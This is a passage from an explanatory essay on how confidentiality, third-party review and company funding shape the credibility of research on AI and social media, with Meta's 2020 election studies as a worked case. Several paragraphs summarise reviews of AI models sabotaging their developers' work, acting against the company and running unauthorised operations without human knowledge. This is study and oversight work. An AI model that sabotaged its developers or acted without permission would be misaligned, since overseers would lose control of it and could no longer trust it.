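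Researchers who keep a copy of an open-weight model do not depend on such a promise. Solaiman and colleagues note that running a model on one's own hardware guarantees access to the same version. But as with the forecasts for Claude, repeating a study on open-weight models tests the method, not the company's figures. When two models differ in training and safeguards, a failure rate of 1 per cent in one is weak evidence about the rate in the other.

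Code and synthetic data let a reader check the calculations without seeing anyone's conversations. The statistician who studies dangerous help could create 1,000 artificial datasets in which she knows the true rate. If her 95 per cent intervals contain that rate in about 950 of them, the method works under the conditions she simulated. Readers could then change those conditions, perhaps by making reviewers miss the same subtle cases, and see whether the intervals still contain the true rate as often.

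Code that passes every check on the artificial data may still give the wrong answer on the company's records if real users ask for dangerous help in ways that the statistician did not simulate. The code must also run outside the company. Solaiman and colleagues warn that code is largely unusable if it depends on software libraries that only one organisation has. A team should therefore try its code on an ordinary university computer before it submits the paper.

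Researchers who have to withhold dangerous prompts can still prove later that they did not change them. On the day of publication, they can release a hash of the file containing the prompts, which is a short string that a program calculates from the file. Changing even one letter of the file would produce a different hash. Once the company has fixed the flaw, the researchers can release the prompts, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that they are the originals. This does not show that the prompts were a fair sample, but it stops the researchers from secretly replacing the ones that worked badly.

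### Having a third party check the secrets

If the evidence has to stay confidential, readers must rely on someone who has seen it. METR has filled this role for Anthropic several times. METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. It found the redactions justified on balance and confirmed that the public version accurately showed where they were. METR (2026) reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and considered the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's published reasons for them.

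A reader needs to know exactly what the reviewer checked. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed another Anthropic report that relied partly on non-public evidence. METR judged the report's claims but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, so the review does not amount to approval of that decision.

Evaluators can make redactions easier to judge by describing what is missing. After METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed the omissions: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background to an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions, though readers could not verify this.

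In early 2026, METR tried to keep more control over a larger review, in which it looked for signs that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could run without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to internal models and non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, but could not make them very hard to stop. The companies saw a draft one week before publication and could comment on it, but they had no right to approve the report.

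However, the companies had agreed which of their secrets METR could disclose, and any of them could have left the project before agreeing. METR would then have published a report on the remaining companies without readers knowing that another had withdrawn. If a company is more likely to leave when its results are bad, the published group will look safer than the industry. METR acknowledges that this pilot could not provide robust accountability.

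METR also describes how its need for good relations with the companies affected the report. It challenged relatively few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An editor might have cut the same claims for lack of evidence, but METR wants these companies to invite it back, so the absence of criticism is not evidence that it found nothing to criticise.

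Short visits also limit what a reviewer can check. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from omissions they mark in the text. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than those of human researchers. Readers can therefore have more confidence in the report's account of what was removed than in the completeness of the search.

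Sharing secrets with a third party creates a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public computer systems. It believes neither attack reached sensitive information. Before giving a small university group unreleased model weights, a company might reasonably ask how the group would withstand similar attacks. The researchers could avoid storing the weights if they were allowed to examine them on the company's computers.

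Reviewers can also do more if a company first states what it believes about its model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims and publish the results. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four such claims, including that training did not reward models for working against the company and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list the questions it could not assess. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI cannot ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

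A statistician could use the same approach for a single number. She and the company would publish a claim and the code for testing it. The claim might be that the chatbot gives dangerous help in fewer than 300 of every million conversations. A reviewer with access would check how the company had drawn its sample, run the code on the real records and report whether the upper limit of the estimate fell below 300. Readers would not see the conversations, but they would know who had tested the claim and what result would have refuted it.

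## Company funding, choice of topics and independence

A company can shape research on its products without changing any results, by funding some questions and not others, choosing who sees its data, and influencing which findings are published and when. Researchers have counted papers and grants in AI, but the fullest record of how a company handles access to its data concerns a social media company.

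### What companies and universities study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers were from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). The researchers used a keyword search, and then a language model that read titles and abstracts, to identify 1,178 papers on safety or reliability.

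Companies produced 383 of these papers, or 33 per cent, and universities produced 795. The companies' share rose to 37 per cent when the team divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so that a paper with two OpenAI scientists among four authors counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Companies also devoted a slightly larger share of their research to safety, about a sixth compared with an eighth for universities.

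The companies' generative AI papers had an average of 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. These totals depend heavily on a few famous papers. The data excluded one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised OpenAI's total for all generative AI by nearly three-quarters.

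The companies' safety research concentrated on training and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers for eight subjects that matter once people use a model, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers mentioned any of them. Companies published 8 papers on misinformation and universities published 53. If companies had given the subject the same share of their papers as universities did, they would have published about 23.

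Accuracy was an exception. Companies published 24 papers on hallucinations and other errors, and universities published 28, but the topic's share of company output was twice its share of university output. Customers complain about wrong answers, so companies have a commercial reason to study these errors.

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on AI researchers' long-standing interest in catastrophic risk. Their counts are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Universities neglected the same subjects, perhaps because they lacked records of how people use chatbots. The keywords were also narrow. The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about patients.

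The sample covers five companies and six American universities, a small part of the field, and includes no Chinese company or European university. The team found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and the universities, but it assigned each author to only one institution. A professor who works for both Stanford and Google would count toward only one of them, which may hide some joint work.

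Universities also steer researchers away from certain topics, even without company influence. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and could not run a planned $300,000 study of how people work with AI. A doctoral student whose adviser cared mainly about benchmark scores planned to include social questions in a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. Company credits could strengthen this preference for computational work, because they reduce the cost of testing a model but do not pay people to take part in an experiment.

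### The comparison with tobacco

In 1954 American cigarette companies took out a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with the people who protect public health. They also set up a research fund, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 it claimed to have spent more than $130 million on independent research and produced nearly 2,600 papers. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) use this history to ask what technology companies gain by funding universities.

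The council had distinguished scientific advisers, but lawyers usually decided what to fund. They turned down proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and some went to studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The scientists could therefore report their results honestly and still help the industry.

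Abdalla and Abdalla examined the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 per cent) had at some time received a grant or award from a large technology company. Among those who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015, the figure was 19 of 33 (58 per cent). With only 33 people, the standard error is almost nine percentage points, so these figures are not good evidence that ethics researchers take company money more often than their colleagues.

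The missing data are a bigger problem, because the brothers could not establish the funding of another 118 professors. If none of these had taken company money, the true share would be 29 per cent of all 267 professors, and if all had, it would be 73 per cent. A professor who has won a company award may also be more likely to put a CV online.

These figures measure contact with companies but not how that contact affects research. A professor who won a small award ten years ago counts the same as one whose laboratory depends on a company today. A better test of influence would compare applicants who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one, to see whether their research topics diverged afterwards.

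The comparison with tobacco divided readers. According to Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial", though some researchers received it well. Academics who saw drafts told the brothers that peer review would protect the field. The brothers answered that medical journals had peer review too. Their answer is convincing on the choice of topics, because reviewers can find mistakes in a paper but can't assess studies that nobody proposed. Google itself treated funding as grounds for suspicion in 2017, when it questioned a critical campaign group's research because Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google, had paid for it.

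Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts cigarette companies, which cast doubt on the harm their products did, with AI companies, which talk constantly about harm their products might do in future. If he is right, company money is more likely to draw safety researchers towards distant catastrophes than to stop them from studying danger. But a company that sincerely feared such a catastrophe would also fund research on it.

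The brothers accept that the analogy is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the damage done by an algorithm is harder to trace than a smoker's death. The brothers do not claim that the companies set out to distort research. But there is some evidence that companies have put pressure on their own scientists. Leaked documents from 2020 show that Google told researchers to "strike a positive tone", and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru said that Google fired her after she resisted its efforts to suppress her work on discrimination. Such pressure could reach a university co-author through a colleague at the company, as with the clearance of drafts.

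Medicine has more direct evidence on sponsorship. *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* describes industry bias as well documented in research on drugs, tobacco and food. This is a good reason to suspect bias in AI research too, though it may differ in size or even direction. Several teams can test one drug for the same outcome, so readers can compare sponsored trials with independent ones, whereas AI evaluators use different tests on models that keep changing. Companies' incentives also differ. A drug company nearly always wants a favourable result, but an AI company may gain from an alarming one if it shows that the company takes safety seriously.

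An experiment could directly measure the bias from company funding. A public funder and an AI company could each pay ten teams, chosen at random from the same pool, to estimate how often the same version of a model gives dangerous answers. If the company's teams consistently reported lower rates, their funding would be the most likely explanation.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

The best-documented case of company control over access concerns Facebook and Instagram, not language models. In 2020 Joshua Tucker and Talia Stroud, academics who chaired committees at Social Science One, chose 15 others to study the platforms' effects on that year's American election. Facebook (2020), now Meta, promised not to restrict their questions or conclusions.

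Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was an independent observer of the Meta 2020 US election research partnership. He sat in on about 350 online meetings, interviewed 41 people, and could read drafts, emails and journal reviews. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about what each side controlled.

| | The academics | Meta |
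|---|---|---|
| Money | Took none from Meta | Paid for the study |
| Design | Chose the questions and methods | Could refuse on privacy or legal grounds, and would not test newly invented features |
| Data | Could check code and watch analyses on a shared screen | Held the raw data on individual users |
| Order of the papers | Agreed to it | Guided it |
| Text | Had the final say | Supplied co-authors and reviewed drafts for privacy and legal problems |
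| Publicity | Hired their own press team | Issued its own statements |

Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project, which he called "independence by permission", should not be a model for others. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". This claim is fair for the analysis and the text, which the academics controlled, but much less fair for the data.

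Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One academic team asked for data on who follows whom and did not get it. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another team on the project had. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding, but in either case the academics could only ask for data they knew about.

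The order of the papers is just as hard to interpret, because Meta could have recommended it to get either good publicity or fast results. The project planned 17 papers, and the first four appeared in July 2023. Meta's researchers had recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. Publishing these first led to headlines suggesting that Facebook had not harmed democracy. But the experiments were also the quickest studies to analyse and the easiest to place in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the order.

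The academics had no control over what Meta did with the findings. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, wrote that the papers added to evidence that the platforms' key features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond the results, and the journal *Science* objected too. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out and held it back only after Tucker and Stroud protested.

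### A feed that changed during the experiment

In one of the four papers, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some volunteers a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. The rest kept Facebook's ordinary feed, in which an algorithm ranks the posts. Over three months, people with the chronological feed spent less time on the platform, but their views did not become significantly more or less polarised. The ordinary feed contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

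However, the ordinary feed did not stay the same throughout the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to it around the election, some to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The published paper on the experiment did not report them. Using a different set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after election day.

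The correction could be large. Suppose that 10 per cent of the content in the chronological feed was untrustworthy. The published difference of 41 per cent then implies 5.9 per cent for the ordinary feed. If the emergency changes had cut the ordinary feed's share by 24 per cent, it would normally have been 7.8 per cent. That is 22 per cent less than in the chronological feed, about half the published difference. The real correction is probably smaller, because the period of change overlapped with only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. The criticism applies most directly to what people saw, and it is less clear whether the changes affected the finding on polarisation.

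Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. They had also preregistered the experiment, writing down their plan before it began. This stopped them from choosing a convenient analysis afterwards, but it didn't prevent Meta from changing its product. The editors of *Science* published an editorial to put the paper in context, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

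The same thing could easily happen with a chatbot. Suppose a statistician measures how well a safety filter works by comparing the public product with an unfiltered version. The unfiltered version gives dangerous help in 200 of every million conversations and the public product does so in 100, so she reports that the filter stops half of these cases. But suppose the company had temporarily tightened the filter after a scandal, and the product usually gives dangerous help in 150 of every million conversations. Then the filter normally stops only a quarter.

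*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that experiments on individuals rest on assumptions that often fail when researchers want to know about effects on a whole society. For instance, a volunteer with a new feed still talks to friends who have the old one. This problem would remain even if the product never changed. Munger, in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, doubts that the results apply to platforms that change faster than anyone can repeat the studies. He would rather have the law compel companies to measure and disclose their own effects.

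### The case for working with companies

Wagner believes that the academics could not have done this research without Meta. Only the company could change the feeds of consenting users and link what they saw to their answers in surveys. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical research on AI is nearly impossible when companies protect their systems as trade secrets, and that academics who want to do good therefore have to accept a conflict of interest. Anthropic's user conversations and the base versions of Claude are recent examples of material that outsiders could not have studied on their own.

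Academics who refuse a flawed partnership may not get anything better. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* reports that Meta had no such partnership for the 2024 election and had made its platforms harder to study. Researchers who work without a company's permission can lose all access. *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health* recounts that in July 2021 Facebook removed the accounts of a team that was collecting political advertisements.

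The dispute over the feed also shows how wider access can help. Bagchi and colleagues found a problem that a group of academics with closer access had missed, or at least had not reported. They used much more limited data, from a dataset that King and Persily had helped to create and that Meta shared under a standard agreement. Meta neither paid for their study nor reviewed it. By 2024, however, Meta had not updated the dataset for two years.

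The AI safety and ethics researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed had similarly mixed feelings. Several doubted the rigour and neutrality of company research but valued the companies' skilled staff and data on real use. One academic wanted companies to be "more academic" when their research is risky or has to be rigorous, instead of relying on internal product tests. Two interviewees cited Facebook's 2014 experiment on how emotions spread between users as an ethical failure. Universities have committees that review such experiments in advance, but other interviewees said that companies and non-profits often lack them.

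The wish for companies to be more academic came from one interviewee, and nearly all the others also worked outside industry, so the study is better evidence of what people outside industry want than of what companies could accept. The study itself proposes that non-profit organisations act as intermediaries, arranging access to company data under independent ethical review.

### Safeguards

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Abdalla and Abdalla want every researcher to publish a complete list of funders and past employers. Such lists would have filled most of the gaps in their own data, and readers could use them to check whether company-funded papers reach different conclusions from others. But disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest or show which research went unfunded.

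Preregistration would work better if it covered the company too. A statistician could ask the company to keep a dated record of every change to the model, its filters and its hidden instructions, and to deposit a copy with a third party before the study starts. She could then exclude the days affected by a change or analyse them separately. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose all major changes to their algorithms, because a company that knows it is being studied could improve its product only until the study ends.

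Pooled funding helps only if the right people choose the projects. The Council for Tobacco Research was a pooled fund, and the industry's lawyers still steered it. Mohamed Abdalla has suggested a central body to manage industry money for leading universities, but he told Williams he was not optimistic, because senior computer scientists with close ties to companies would resist it. He also thought the first university to refuse company money would suffer most, since the others would keep taking it. The Alignment Project is closer to what he wants, because a government institute runs the selection. However, a pooled fund cannot make a company open its records.

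The academics working with Meta controlled the text, so they did not have to endorse Clegg's interpretation. They also took no money from Meta and relied on their own institutions to pay for research assistants and a press team. Many researchers do not have that support, and Wagner doubts that academics in poorer countries could have joined on those terms.

Abdalla and Abdalla would accept company funding for technical problems but require financial independence from anyone who studies a technology's effects on society. For statisticians, the line might fall between developing methods and evaluating the company's products. A company grant to develop a better watermark test creates little conflict of interest, since other people can check the mathematics. The conflict is serious when the grant is for estimating how often the company's own chatbot gives dangerous help, because few people can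 check the answer. A statistician doing that work should use the company's data but get funding elsewhere, which requires a public body or a foundation that is willing to pay.
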